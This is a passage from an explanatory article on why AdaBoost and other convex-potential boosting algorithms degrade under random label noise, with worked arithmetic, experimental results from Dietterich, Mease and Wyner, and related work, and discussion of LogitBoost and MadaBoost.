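# Random label noise and the failure of convex-potential boosting algorithms

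## Boosting, margins and random label noise

Boosting is a machine learning method that turns many rough prediction rules into one accurate rule. A boosting algorithm finds the rough rules one at a time, each time giving extra weight to the training examples that earlier rules got wrong, and then combines the rules in a vote. The method depends on the training examples being labeled correctly, because the algorithm gives extra weight to mislabeled examples just as it does to hard ones.

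Boosting began with a theoretical question from Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who asked whether a learning method that does only slightly better than guessing could be "boosted" into one of any desired accuracy. Robert Schapire showed in 1989 that it could, and in 1995 he and Yoav Freund introduced AdaBoost, the first boosting algorithm that was easy to use in practice. It won them the Gödel Prize in 2003 (Høgsgaard, 2026, *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*). People still use its successors, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, on tabular data.

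### Rough rules and weak learners

Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, introduces boosting with a spam filter. Each email in a collection is labeled +1 for spam or −1 for legitimate mail, and an email together with its label is a labeled example. It is hard to write a single rule that classifies nearly all of the emails correctly, but easy to find rules of thumb, such as predicting spam if the phrase "buy now" occurs and legitimate mail otherwise. This rule misses most spam but is more accurate than random guessing.

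A base classifier is a simple rule h that takes an example x and returns +1 or −1. (Some versions of boosting allow any value between −1 and +1, with the absolute value expressing confidence.) A weak learner is a procedure that produces base classifiers. The boosting algorithm, or booster, gives it the training examples with a weight on each, where the weights add up to 1. The weak learner returns a base classifier whose weighted error, the total weight of the examples it gets wrong, is below one half. The edge, written g, is one half minus the weighted error, so a base classifier with a weighted error of 0.4 has an edge of 0.1.

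This requirement is stronger than it may seem, because the weak learner must find a base classifier with an edge for every possible weighting of the examples, including those that put almost all the weight on a few awkward emails. If all the weight is on spam that lacks the phrase "buy now", the rule above has a weighted error of 1, and the weak learner must find a different rule. This is how the booster gets new information from the weak learner.

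### AdaBoost step by step

AdaBoost starts with m labeled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) and gives each the weight 1/m. It then repeats the following round.

1. Call the weak learner with the current weights and receive a base classifier h.
2. Compute its weighted error e, the sum of the weights of the examples where h(x) differs from y.
3. Give h the vote weight α = ½ ln((1 − e)/e).
4. Multiply the weight of each example by exp(−α) if h got it right and by exp(α) if h got it wrong, then rescale all of the weights so that they again add up to 1.

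After T rounds the final classifier is the weighted vote

H(x) = sign(α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)).

More accurate base classifiers get larger vote weights. A weighted error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0, an error of 0.4 gives about 0.2, and an error of 0.1 gives about 1.1.

Suppose there are ten examples with a weight of 0.1 each, and the first base classifier gets three of them wrong. Then e = 0.3 and α = ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the three misclassified examples by about 1.53 and the other seven by about 0.65. After rescaling, each of the three has a weight of 0.167 and each of the seven a weight of 0.071, so the three misclassified examples together have half of the total weight. This happens in every round, whatever the error, because before rescaling the misclassified group and the correctly classified group each have a total weight of √(e(1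 − e)). The base classifier just added therefore has no edge under the new weights, and the weak learner cannot return it again in the next round.

### The margin

The margin of an example is its label times the weighted vote. It is positive when the vote is correct, and large when the vote is also one-sided. Dividing the margin by the sum of the vote weights gives the normalized margin, which lies between −1 and +1.

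Suppose three base classifiers with vote weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, totaling 2.0, classify four spam emails, so every correct label is +1.

| Email | Votes of the three classifiers | Margin | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | +1, −1, +1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | −1, +1, +1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | −1, −1, +1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The vote is right on A, B and C, though only barely on C, and wrong on D. Suppose somebody marks email A as legitimate by mistake. The three classifiers still correctly agree that A is spam, but its label is now −1, so its margin drops from 2.0, the largest in the set, to −2.0, the smallest.

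For a whole data set, γ is the smallest normalized margin among its examples. On emails A, B and C, γ is 0.1. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, call a data set boostable with margin γ > 0 if some weighted vote over the base classifiers gives every example a normalized margin of at least γ.

If some weighted vote gives every example a normalized margin of at least γ, then the average margin is at least γ under any weighting of the examples. This average is also an average over the base classifiers in the vote, so at least one of them must have a weighted average of y·h(x) of at least γ. For a single classifier with outputs of ±1, weighted error e and edge g, that average is (1 − e) − e = 2g. So for every weighting there is a base classifier with an edge of at least γ/2. Conversely, if every weighting admits a base classifier with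 edge g, then some weighted vote gives every example a normalized margin of at least 2g, which Schapire points out follows from John von Neumann's minmax theorem in game theory.

On clean data with margin γ, AdaBoost drives the training error on m examples to zero in a number of rounds of order (log m)/γ². This is because, with an edge of at least g in every round, the training error after T rounds is at most exp(−2g²T), and an error below 1/m must be zero. With a thousand examples and an edge of 0.1 in every round, 346 rounds are enough. If AdaBoost runs for about twice as long, every training example also has a normalized margin above g/2, by a bound that Høgsgaard uses.

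Margins help to explain why AdaBoost's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero, a result that puzzled early users of boosting. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran AdaBoost on a standard letter-recognition data set, with a decision-tree program as the weak learner. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds the combined vote made no mistakes on the training data and had a test error of 8.4%, which fell to 3.1% by round 1,000. The margins had also grown. At round 5, about 7.7% of the training examples had a normalized margin below 0.5, and by round 100 none did. AdaBoost kept concentrating on the examples with the smallest margins, and on this data that improved its predictions. A mislabeled example also has a small margin, so AdaBoost concentrates on fitting its wrong label too.

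### Random classification noise

Labels come from people, instruments or other programs, and some of them are wrong. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gave a simple mathematical model of these errors. Its example is a customs official who learns to spot smugglers by searching travelers and noting who was carrying contraband. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds goods that someone else hid in an innocent traveler's luggage. In the model, each traveler is mislabeled independently and with the same probability, while the description of the traveler (hairstyle, nervousness and so on) stays accurate.

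In random classification noise, each label flips independently with the same probability η, called the noise rate. The model requires η to be below ½, because at ½ the observed labels contain no information about the true ones, and above ½ they favour the opposite of the correct rule.

With noise there are two ways to score a rule. Its clean error is the share of examples on which it disagrees with the true label, and its noisy error is the share on which it disagrees with the label after the flips. A perfect rule at a noise rate of 10% has a clean error of 0% and a noisy error of 10%, since it disagrees with precisely the labels that flipped. More generally, a rule disagrees with a noisy label either because the rule is wrong and the label did not flip, or because the rule is right and the label did. Adding the two cases gives

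noisy error = η + (1 − 2η) × clean error.

At 10% noise, a rule with a clean error of 5% therefore has a noisy error of 14%, and a coin flip has an error of 50% on both. The formula applies to rules that do not depend on which labels flipped. A rule that memorizes the training set, flips included, has a noisy error of 0% on that set and a clean error of about 10%. Zero training error, which AdaBoost achieves on clean data, is thus the wrong goal on noisy data. Kearns stresses in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* that the goal is still a low error on the true labels, even though the learner never receives them.

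### Why random flips are the mildest kind of error

The formula also shows why this kind of noise ought to be manageable. Noisy error increases linearly with clean error, so a rule that beats another on the true labels also beats it on the noisy ones. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, centers the theory on this preserved ranking. In principle, a learner could simply compare every candidate rule on a large enough sample and keep the one with the fewest disagreements. The noise shrinks the gaps between rules by the factor 1 − 2η, so telling them apart takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data. That is about 1.6 times as many examples at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. But Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, so practical algorithms need a faster way to find a good rule, such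 as boosting.

A second reason for optimism is that random flips are predictable on average, so an algorithm can often cancel them out. Suppose that it needs the average of y·h(x) over the clean data, which is twice the edge of h when all examples have equal weight. After the flips, a label y contributes (1 − η)y − ηy = (1 − 2η)y on average. The noisy average is therefore the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2η, and dividing by that number recovers it. Kearns proved more generally that any class of rules that an algorithm can learn efficiently from averages of this kind, without looking at individual examples, is also efficiently learnable under random flips at any rate below ½. AdaBoost does look at individual examples, since each example's weight depends on its own label.

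Real labeling errors are usually less regular than uniform random flips. In *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) give the example of handwriting, where a cursive "e" is much easier to mistake for an "a" than a printed capital is. They add that the error rates of human annotators are known not to be uniform. Other models let the flip probability vary from example to example, or let an adversary decide which labels to corrupt. Uniform random flips are a special case of both, so they are a good minimum test even though they describe actual annotators poorly. If a booster fails on a data set with uniform flips, no guarantee under either broader model can hold for it on the same data with the same base classifiers.

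Long and Servedio use a fairly weak standard for noise tolerance. A booster tolerates random noise at rate η if, whenever the clean data is boostable, its accuracy on the true labels reaches 1 − η, up to any small shortfall. At 10% noise, that means 90% accuracy, although a perfect rule exists. They proved that a large class of boosters, including AdaBoost, cannot meet this standard. At any noise rate above zero, there is a data set that such a booster learns perfectly from clean labels but on which random label flips cut its accuracy to 50%. Schapire's 1990 paper had already asked for boosters that work on noisy data, so the result was discouraging, but it left open what causes the failure. The cause could be AdaBoost's way of weighting examples, the function of the margins that it reduces, or its use of a single weighted vote, and an algorithm designer can change any of these. The question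 is which changes make boosting tolerate noise, and how much accuracy they recover. It matters beyond spam filters because the labels may come from an overseer, a person or an AI system whose judgments serve as the training signal for another system, and overseers make mistakes.

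## How AdaBoost responds to mislabeled examples

AdaBoost increases a mislabeled example's weight each time a base classifier's prediction differs from the example's given label, which can happen in every round.

### How fast the weight grows

In each round, AdaBoost increases the weight of a misclassified example relative to a correctly classified one by a factor of exp(2α) = (1 − e)/e, where e is the weighted error of that round's base classifier. If e is 0.3, this factor is 7/3, or about 2.3. After ten such rounds, an example that every classifier got wrong has (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, times the weight of an example that every classifier got right. This ratio grows faster when the base classifiers are more accurate. After ten rounds, it is about 58 if e is always 0.4, and about a million if e is always 0.2.

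Correctly labeled examples rarely go through ten straight misses. Some classifiers get a borderline email right and others get it wrong, so its weight goes up and down. If classifiers miss it in five of the ten rounds, its weight ends up about 69 times that of an easy email. But every good base classifier gets an easy email with a flipped label, like email A in the earlier table, "wrong" in every round, so its weight only goes up.

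The weights must add up to 1, so this growth has a limit. Suppose one label in a set of a thousand emails is wrong. Each time a base classifier with a weighted error of 0.3 disagrees with that label, AdaBoost multiplies the email's share of the total weight by 1/(2 × 0.3), or about 1.67. After ten such misses the email holds 17% of the total weight, and after twelve it holds 46%. Any base classifier that disagrees with the label now has a weighted error of at least 0.46, including one that is right about the other 999 emails. To get a larger edge, the weak learner has to return a classifier that agrees with the wrong label, even if that makes it less accurate on the other emails.

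This happens sooner when more labels are wrong. Suppose that 10% of the labels are flipped and that one base classifier always predicts the true label. The weak learner returns it in the first round with a weighted error of 0.1. After each round, AdaBoost reweights the examples so that those the latest classifier missed hold half of the total weight. Here those are the mislabeled examples, so the perfect classifier now has a weighted error of 0.5 and no edge. After that, the mislabeled examples' share of the weight tends to stay near one half. If it falls below half, classifiers that predict the true labels have an edge again, and adding one raises the share. If it rises above half, classifiers that agree with the wrong labels have the edge, and adding one lowers it.

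This does not ruin the final vote by itself. In the example, the perfect classifier has a vote weight of ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, while a later classifier with a weighted error of 0.4 has a weight of only 0.2. It would take six such classifiers, all wrong about the same email, to outvote the perfect one. The damage therefore depends on whether the later classifiers' mistakes fall on the same examples and add up, or fall on different examples and cancel out. Much of the disagreement in the experimental literature is about which happens.

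### Dietterich's experiments

The best-known measurements come from Dietterich (2000), *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*. Dietterich used decision trees grown by C4.5, a standard program, as the base classifiers. A decision tree labels an example by applying a sequence of tests to its features. Dietterich ran AdaBoost for up to 100 rounds on 33 public data sets and compared it with a single tree and with bagging, which trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set and gives every tree an equal vote.

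AdaBoost did best on the original data. Counting only statistically significant differences, it beat the single tree on 17 data sets and never lost to it. It beat bagging on eight, lost to it on one and tied on 24. Dietterich then gave wrong labels to a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples in nine of the data sets. Each cell below gives wins, losses and ties for the method named first.

| Labels changed | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging | Bagging against a single tree |
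|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 6–0–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 5–0–4 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 7–0–2 |

With only 5% of the labels wrong, AdaBoost had lost its advantage over the single tree, and at 20% it lost to the single tree on six of the nine data sets. Bagging improved its record against the single tree over the same range. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out 36.8% of the training examples on average, so each mislabeled example is missing from more than a third of the trees. Dietterich suggests that bagging does better because the noise therefore affects the trees differently and voting cancels out these differences, but did not test this explanation.

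He tested the explanation for AdaBoost's failure on a medical data set called "sick". With 20% noise, 560 of its 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. Their combined share of the weight rose quickly to one half and stayed there. The average mislabeled example therefore had 2.5 times its starting weight and the average clean example had 0.625 times, a ratio of four to one. This matches the arithmetic above.

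The individual trees became less accurate as a result. With half of the total weight on wrong labels, the weak learner in effect faces a noise rate close to 50%, at which labels are useless, although the true rate is 20%. The error rates of the trees on "sick" rose to about 0.45, close to random guessing, and pairs of trees agreed hardly more often than chance. On this data set, AdaBoost went from the most accurate of the ensemble methods to the least accurate. On another, "segment", many trees had error rates above 0.5.

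Dietterich changed the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so a fifth of the test labels were wrong too, and even a perfect tree would have had a measured error of 0.20. At this noise rate, a measured error of 0.45 corresponds to a clean error of about 0.42, so the trees were poor even when judged against correct labels. With two classes, the measured gaps between methods are only 60% of the true gaps, so some of the ties at 20% noise may hide real differences.

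Dietterich chose the nine data sets because at least two of the ensemble methods had already differed significantly on each, so they are not a random selection. He also points out that the significance test finds differences too often. Neither weakness is likely to explain AdaBoost's change from five wins and no losses against bagging to no wins and six losses.

### Other early experiments

Quinlan (1996) had found signs of the problem some years before, in *Bagging, Boosting, and C4.5*, when he boosted the same kind of trees on 27 data sets without adding any noise. Boosting reduced the average error more than bagging did, but it increased the error on six data sets, sometimes after very few rounds. On the iris data, the three species of flower began with equal weight but had very unequal weight by the fifth round. Stopping as soon as the combined vote made no mistakes on the training data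 gave worse results on most of the data sets, which is evidence against the idea that too many rounds caused the problem. According to Dietterich, Quinlan reported in a talk that same year that boosted trees did badly when he added noise.

Richard Maclin and David Opitz compared bagging and boosting in 1997, then included noise in a longer study, *Popular Ensemble Methods*. They corrupted 5% to 30% of the values in four data sets and trained neural networks as the base classifiers. As the noise increased, the benefit of bagging generally grew, while the benefit of boosting shrank or turned into a loss. The corruption affected the input features as well as the labels, so this was not pure label noise. A second test, on artificial data, was closer to it. The true boundary was a straight line, each base classifier was a single straight-line separator, and they mislabeled examples on only one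 side of the boundary. Bagging's error did not rise as the number of classifiers grew, but boosting's sometimes did. They also cite 1999 tests by Bauer and Kohavi, in which boosting seemed to raise the error on data sets where it made the predictions more variable.

### Can deep trees contain the damage?

David Mease and Abraham Wyner argue that the conventional reading of these results is wrong, and that boosting can fit every wrong label in the training set and still predict well. In *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (2008), they generated 200 training examples with 20 features, made the true label depend on the sum of five of them, and flipped 10% of the labels. They ran AdaBoost with stumps, which are trees with a single test, and with trees that had eight leaves. After 1,000 rounds, the larger trees had the lower error in 96 of 100 runs, by three percentage points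 on average. This contradicted the standard advice to use the simplest trees on noisy data because they have less capacity to fit the noise. Without noise, the stumps had the lower error in 81 of 100 runs. On the noisy data, the larger trees had an error of 24.6% against noisy labels, which corresponds to about 18% against the true ones.

*Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) uses a geometric example to explain why flexible trees limit the damage from mislabeled points. It spreads 20 points evenly over a square, so that each has its own row and column in a 20-by-20 grid. The best prediction is +1 everywhere, but five of the points are labeled −1. Trees that can test both coordinates can put a small box around each of the five, and the boxes cover 5 of the 400 cells, or 1.25% of the square. Trees that can test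 only one of the coordinates must mislabel a whole strip for each point, or 25% of the square. A vote of stumps is wrong wherever a row containing a mislabeled point crosses a column containing one, which is 25 cells, or 6.25%. All three classifiers fit the training labels perfectly, but the one with the most flexible trees is wrong over the smallest area. With more features, the boxes take up an even smaller share of the space.

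A single deep tree does not usually find such small boxes, but many rounds of boosting can. Wyner and colleagues gave 5,000 training examples 20 random features and the same true label, then flipped 1,000 of the labels. AdaBoost, using trees up to eight tests deep, fitted all 5,000 labels, including the flipped ones. It misclassified 14.3% of 10,000 new examples after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, also fits the training data perfectly, but it misclassifies roughly 20% of new examples in this setting.

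To see why the extra rounds helped, they split the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. Each block fit the whole training set by itself. The blocks made their mistakes in different places near the mislabeled points, so adding them together canceled many of the mistakes. They call the result "spiked-smooth" because the final classifier has narrow spikes at the wrong labels and is smooth elsewhere.

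They also tested real data. On 5,404 recordings of nasal and oral vowels, they flipped 100 training labels and compared AdaBoost with a random forest, which is bagging with an extra random choice of features at each test. AdaBoost's test error rose from 9.0% to 10.2%, the forest's from 9.4% to 10.0%, and nearest neighbor's from 10.5% to 12.6%. On five smaller data sets they flipped 5% of the training labels, with these increases in test error, in percentage points:

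| Method | Haberman | Breast cancer | Voting | Pima | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbor | 1.55 | 2.29 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 0.68 |

These losses are small, so it is hard to maintain that a few wrong labels always wreck AdaBoost. But the comparison with nearest neighbor somewhat favors AdaBoost, because nearest neighbor is known to handle noise badly. Against the random forest, AdaBoost did worse on the vowel data and much worse on the voting data.

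Tree size cannot fully explain why these results differ from Dietterich's, since C4.5 also grows full decision trees, and AdaBoost still lost to bagging on five of nine data sets at 5% noise. Part of the difference is in what the researchers measured, because AdaBoost can lose little accuracy compared with its own results on clean data and still fall behind bagging. Another part may be the number of rounds. In the simulation with 5,000 examples, most of the benefit came in the first 100 rounds, but the error kept falling for hundreds more. Dietterich stopped at 100, or earlier if a tree's weighted error went above one half. Nobody in these studies reran Dietterich's noisy data sets for 1,000 rounds, so this second explanation remains a guess.

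Local fitting also needs features that let a tree isolate the mislabeled example. In the simulations every feature was a continuous number, so no two examples had identical features. If a spam filter only checks whether each email contains certain phrases, a mislabeled email may have the same features as dozens of correctly labeled ones, and no tree can separate them. Simple base classifiers have the same problem even on continuous features. The simulations do not contradict Long and Servedio's theorem, because it allows a fixed set of base classifiers that cannot isolate the mislabeled examples.

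Mease and Wyner's 2008 paper drew several published replies. One was Bickel and Ritov's *Response to Mease and Wyner* (2008), subtitled "And Yet It Overfits". In another, published alongside the paper, Kristin Bennett argued that AdaBoost learns so slowly in some of the paper's runs that stopping after 1,000 rounds is still stopping early, while in others it finishes learning long before then and hardly changes afterward. She also disputed one of the paper's more surprising results, that LogitBoost, a variant designed to cope better with noise, did worse than AdaBoost in 96 of 100 runs. According to Bennett, Mease and Wyner had run LogitBoost until it failed numerically, and with a sensible stopping point it did as well as AdaBoost or better.

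### Gradient-boosted trees today

Most people who boost trees now use a related method called gradient boosting, in programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. It fits each new tree to the residuals, which measure how far the current prediction is from each label, instead of giving the weak learner new weights as AdaBoost does. For two-class problems the usual residual can never exceed 1, which limits the influence of any one example. A mislabeled example keeps its influence, however, because its residual stays large for as long as the model predicts the true label. *ITBoost* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the boundary between the two classes breaking into fragments as the noise rises from 10% to 30%.

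Recent tests agree that gradient-boosted trees lose accuracy when labels are wrong, but disagree on which program is most robust. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) compares XGBoost and LightGBM with a plain version of gradient boosting. XGBoost and the plain version were about equally accurate before labels were flipped, but XGBoost was far less robust to the flipping, and LightGBM did almost exactly as badly. XGBoost was still slightly more robust than a random forest, contrary to what Dietterich's results for bagging would suggest. For regression, *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) reports that LightGBM is considerably more sensitive to outliers than XGBoost, even with loss functions meant to limit their influence. The two results need not conflict, because an outlier in a numerical target can be arbitrarily large, unlike the error from a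 flipped label.

The strongest competition to boosting now comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. They take a new training set as input and predict from it directly. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces one of these models, tests the effect of noise by replacing up to 50% of the training labels with random ones in six two-class data sets that were nearly noise-free. If both classes are equally likely, about half of the random labels are still correct, so the highest setting corresponds to a noise rate of around 25%. TabICLv2 and another foundation model, RealTabPFN-2.5, tended to lose less accuracy than the tree-based methods, including a CatBoost ensemble with early stopping. The developers of one of the competing models ran this test, and it covers six data sets, but the tree methods were not configured to do badly.

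One way to make tree boosting more robust to label noise is to clean the data first. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, adapted methods for detecting wrong labels from deep learning and added one of their own. On Adult, a standard data set of census records, detection was more than 99% accurate at every noise level they tried. Another way is to change what the booster optimizes. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, maximize the average margin while keeping the weighted vote on every example between −½ and +½, so that no example can have a large negative margin. They report that the method is resilient to noise and also accurate without it, and that some earlier robust boosters did poorly even on clean data.

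Su and colleagues try to separate mislabeled examples from hard ones. Their method, ITBoost, records whether each example's residual was positive or negative in every round, and reduces the weight of examples whose record looks random. They report better results under noise than the leading boosting programs, but their reasoning is questionable. An easy example with a flipped label should have a very regular record, since good trees miss it every time, so ITBoost would treat its label as trustworthy. Also, under the logistic loss, which Su and colleagues use in their theoretical analysis, a residual always has the same sign as the label, so the record would never change for any example, clean or not. The method needs a loss under which predictions can overshoot the label, such as squared error.

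Su and colleagues acknowledge that systematic labeling errors, such as an annotator always marking a certain kind of email as spam, leave stable patterns that look just like genuinely hard cases. They write that no method can tell the two apart without some clean data or outside supervision.

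## Convex potential functions and LogitBoost

AdaBoost's weights grow so quickly because it uses an exponential function, which an algorithm designer can replace with another. *Potential Boosters?* (Duffy and Helmbold) recounts that in the late 1990s several research groups independently noticed that AdaBoost performs a kind of gradient descent, repeatedly taking the step along which a total loss falls fastest. *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent* (Mason, Baxter and colleagues, 1999) described boosting in general this way. Changing the loss produces a new booster, and the obvious next step was to look for a loss that puts less weight on mislabeled examples.

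### Boosting as descent on a potential

A potential function φ assigns a cost to each margin z, with lower margins usually costing more. The booster tries to lower the sum over all m training examples,

P = φ(z₁) + φ(z₂) + … + φ(zₘ).

Boosters minimize a downward-sloping potential instead of the number of mistakes, because a small change in a vote weight usually changes no predictions, so the count gives the booster no direction to move in. The potential, rescaled if necessary, lies above the count of mistakes, so lowering P lowers an upper limit on the number of mistakes.

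Suppose the booster adds a small amount δ to the vote weight of a base classifier h. The margin of each example rises by δ if h classifies it correctly and falls by δ if not, which is a change of δ·y·h(x). The cost of the example changes by this amount times the slope φ′(z). Adding up the examples, P falls at the rate

w₁y₁h(x₁) + w₂y₂h(x₂) + … + wₘyₘh(xₘ), where wᵢ = −φ′(zᵢ).

The weight of an example is therefore minus the slope of the potential at its margin. An example gets a large weight where the potential is steep, because a small gain in margin there lowers the potential a lot. When the weights are normalized to sum to 1, the sum above equals twice the edge of h, so P falls fastest along the base classifier with the lowest weighted error, which is what a good weak learner returns.

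The booster then increases the vote weight α of this classifier until P stops falling. For the potential exp(−z), adding h with vote weight α multiplies P by

(1 − e) exp(−α) + e exp(α),

where e is the weighted error. This is smallest at α = ½ ln((1 − e)/e), which is AdaBoost's vote weight. The weights exp(−z) then change exactly as in AdaBoost's reweighting step. Each round multiplies P by 2√(e(1 − e)), which is at most exp(−2g²), and this gives the bound on AdaBoost's training error from the first section.

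### What counts as a convex potential function

Long and Servedio call φ a convex potential function if it meets five conditions:

- It never increases as the margin grows, so no example has a negative weight. Squared error, (1 − z)², fails this condition because it rises again once the margin passes 1.
- It is convex, which means that its downward slope never gets steeper as the margin grows. An example's weight therefore never falls as its margin gets worse. Convexity also means that any low point of P is the lowest one, so descent cannot get stuck in a worse one.
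- Its slope changes continuously, so a tiny change in the vote cannot make a weight jump.
- It slopes downward at a margin of zero. Every margin is zero before the first round, and without this condition every weight would be zero too, leaving the weak learner nothing to work with.
- It approaches zero as the margin grows. Examples that the vote classifies correctly by a wide margin then cost almost nothing, and their weights fade. Under the straight line φ(z) = −z, which fails this condition, every example would keep the same weight forever, and the weak learner could return the same classifier in every round.

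A convex potential booster lowers P for a function of this kind by adjusting a weighted vote over a fixed set of base classifiers. AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost all use potentials that meet the definition. The last three columns give an example's weight at three margins.

| Booster | Potential φ(z) | Weight −φ′(z) | z = 5 | z = 0 | z = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | exp(−z) | exp(−z) | 0.007 | 1 | 148 |
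| LogitBoost | ln(1 + exp(−z)) | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| MadaBoost | 1 − z if z ≤ 0, exp(−z) if z > 0 | 1 if z ≤ 0, exp(−z) if z > 0 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |

The three boosters weight correctly classified examples almost identically but differ on misclassified ones. Only the ratios between weights matter, since the booster rescales them. An example at margin −5 has 148 times the weight of an example at margin 0 under AdaBoost, about twice the weight under LogitBoost, and the same weight under MadaBoost.

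### LogitBoost

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) introduced LogitBoost in *Additive Logistic Regression* as part of a statistical explanation of boosting. Logistic regression estimates the probability p that an example is positive by modeling the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of terms. A boosted vote F(x) is also a sum of terms, so they interpreted it as an estimate of the log odds. (They used half the log odds, which changes only the scale.) A vote of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a vote of 2.2 means 90%. This model gives the observed label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the negative logarithm of that probability is LogitBoost's potential function, ln(1 + exp(−z)). Minimizing the potential is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way to fit a logistic regression.

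Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani also showed that AdaBoost's potential leads to the same vote as LogitBoost's, up to a factor of two, if there is unlimited data and the vote can take any value at each x. Suppose that many spam emails have identical features and 10% of them carry the wrong label. The average potential over these emails is lowest at a vote of ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, for AdaBoost and ln 9, or about 2.2, for LogitBoost. Both votes are positive, so both boosters classify the emails correctly, and both votes correspond to a 90% probability of spam.

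A round of LogitBoost fits numbers instead of classes:

1. Compute the current probability p for each example, and write its label as y* = 1 if positive and 0 if negative.
2. Give the example the target (y* − p)/(p(1 − p)) and the regression weight p(1 − p).
3. Fit a function f, such as a small tree that outputs numbers, to these targets by weighted least squares.
4. Add f to the vote F.

This is Newton's method, which uses both the slope and the curvature of the potential to choose the step size. The regression weight is the curvature, which does not depend on the example's label and is largest for borderline examples. The label affects the target, and the target times the regression weight is y* − p, whose absolute value is the LogitBoost weight in the table.

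Suppose a spam email has a vote of 5 but is mislabeled as legitimate. Then p is 0.993, the target is about −149 and the regression weight is about 0.0066. The email's influence on the fit, measured by the weight times the size of the target, is 0.99. Targets this large can cause numerical trouble, so Friedman and colleagues recommend limiting their size to some value between 2 and 4. With a limit of 4, the email's influence falls to less than 0.03. In practice, LogitBoost can therefore nearly ignore a badly misclassified example, although they present the limit as a numerical safeguard and not as protection against noise. Pure descent on the potential has no such limit. Long and Servedio analyze pure descent and do not claim that their theorem applies directly to every original algorithm, though they expect the originals to be just as vulnerable.

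### Why capped weights looked like a cure

In *A more robust boosting algorithm*, Freund (2009) argues that LogitBoost tolerates label noise much better than AdaBoost because its weights on mislabeled examples are bounded, whereas AdaBoost's can grow without limit.

The original paper on LogitBoost offers little evidence on this point. Its noisiest simulation has 400 examples from each of two classes that overlap so much that the best possible rule has an error of 25%. The test error of boosted stumps rose slowly after about 50 rounds, and Friedman and colleagues report similar results for all the boosting algorithms they compared, including LogitBoost. On real data they found no consistent difference between the methods, except that the original AdaBoost did worse with stumps on the two larger data sets. LogitBoost's clearest advantage was in a simulation with five classes and no noise,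 where its error after 800 rounds was 0.19, against 0.32 for two other versions of AdaBoost. They attribute this to how it handles several classes at once.

Watanabe and Domingo, in *MadaBoost*, aimed at noise more directly. They suspected that the uncontrolled growth of the weights was the root of AdaBoost's problems, so they made one change, capping each example's weight at its starting value. When data is plentiful, the cap also lets the booster draw fresh examples each round and keep each one with probability equal to its weight divided by its starting value. This doesn't work for AdaBoost because its weights can exceed their starting values, which would make the probability greater than 1.

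The proof that boosting still works with capped weights covers only a variant of MadaBoost that treats each base classifier as if it had roughly half its actual edge. It also assumes that the edges never increase from one round to the next. For a thousand clean examples and an edge of 0.1 in every round, the bound for this variant is about 50,000 rounds, compared with 346 for AdaBoost. In the paper's experiments, though, MadaBoost itself boosted about as well as AdaBoost.

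Watanabe and Domingo also proved that MadaBoost is robust to random classification noise. Their proof shows that MadaBoost can work entirely from averages of the kind that Kearns studied. A learner can correct these averages for the flipped labels and so compute its weights as if the labels were clean. The proof does not cover running MadaBoost directly on the noisy labels, as one would with AdaBoost. Long and Servedio's theorem is about that direct procedure, so the two results do not conflict.

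LogitBoost's potential has a firmer guarantee on clean data, where Duffy and Helmbold proved that descent on it turns any weak learner into an accurate one. They also proved that plain descent can fail, even without noise, on potentials that flatten out for badly misclassified examples, including one from Mason and colleagues. Under such a potential, an example that the vote gets badly wrong may get hardly more weight than one it gets right. A weak learner can then keep finding base classifiers with an edge while a fixed share of the examples stays permanently misclassified. Convex potentials that cap the weights therefore looked like a good compromise, since they could still boost.

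### What a cap cannot do

Mislabeled examples can still receive half of the total weight when the weights are capped. In the earlier example, 10% of the labels are flipped and one base classifier always predicts the true label. AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost each increase that classifier's vote until it has no edge left. Each mislabeled example then has nine times the weight of a clean one.

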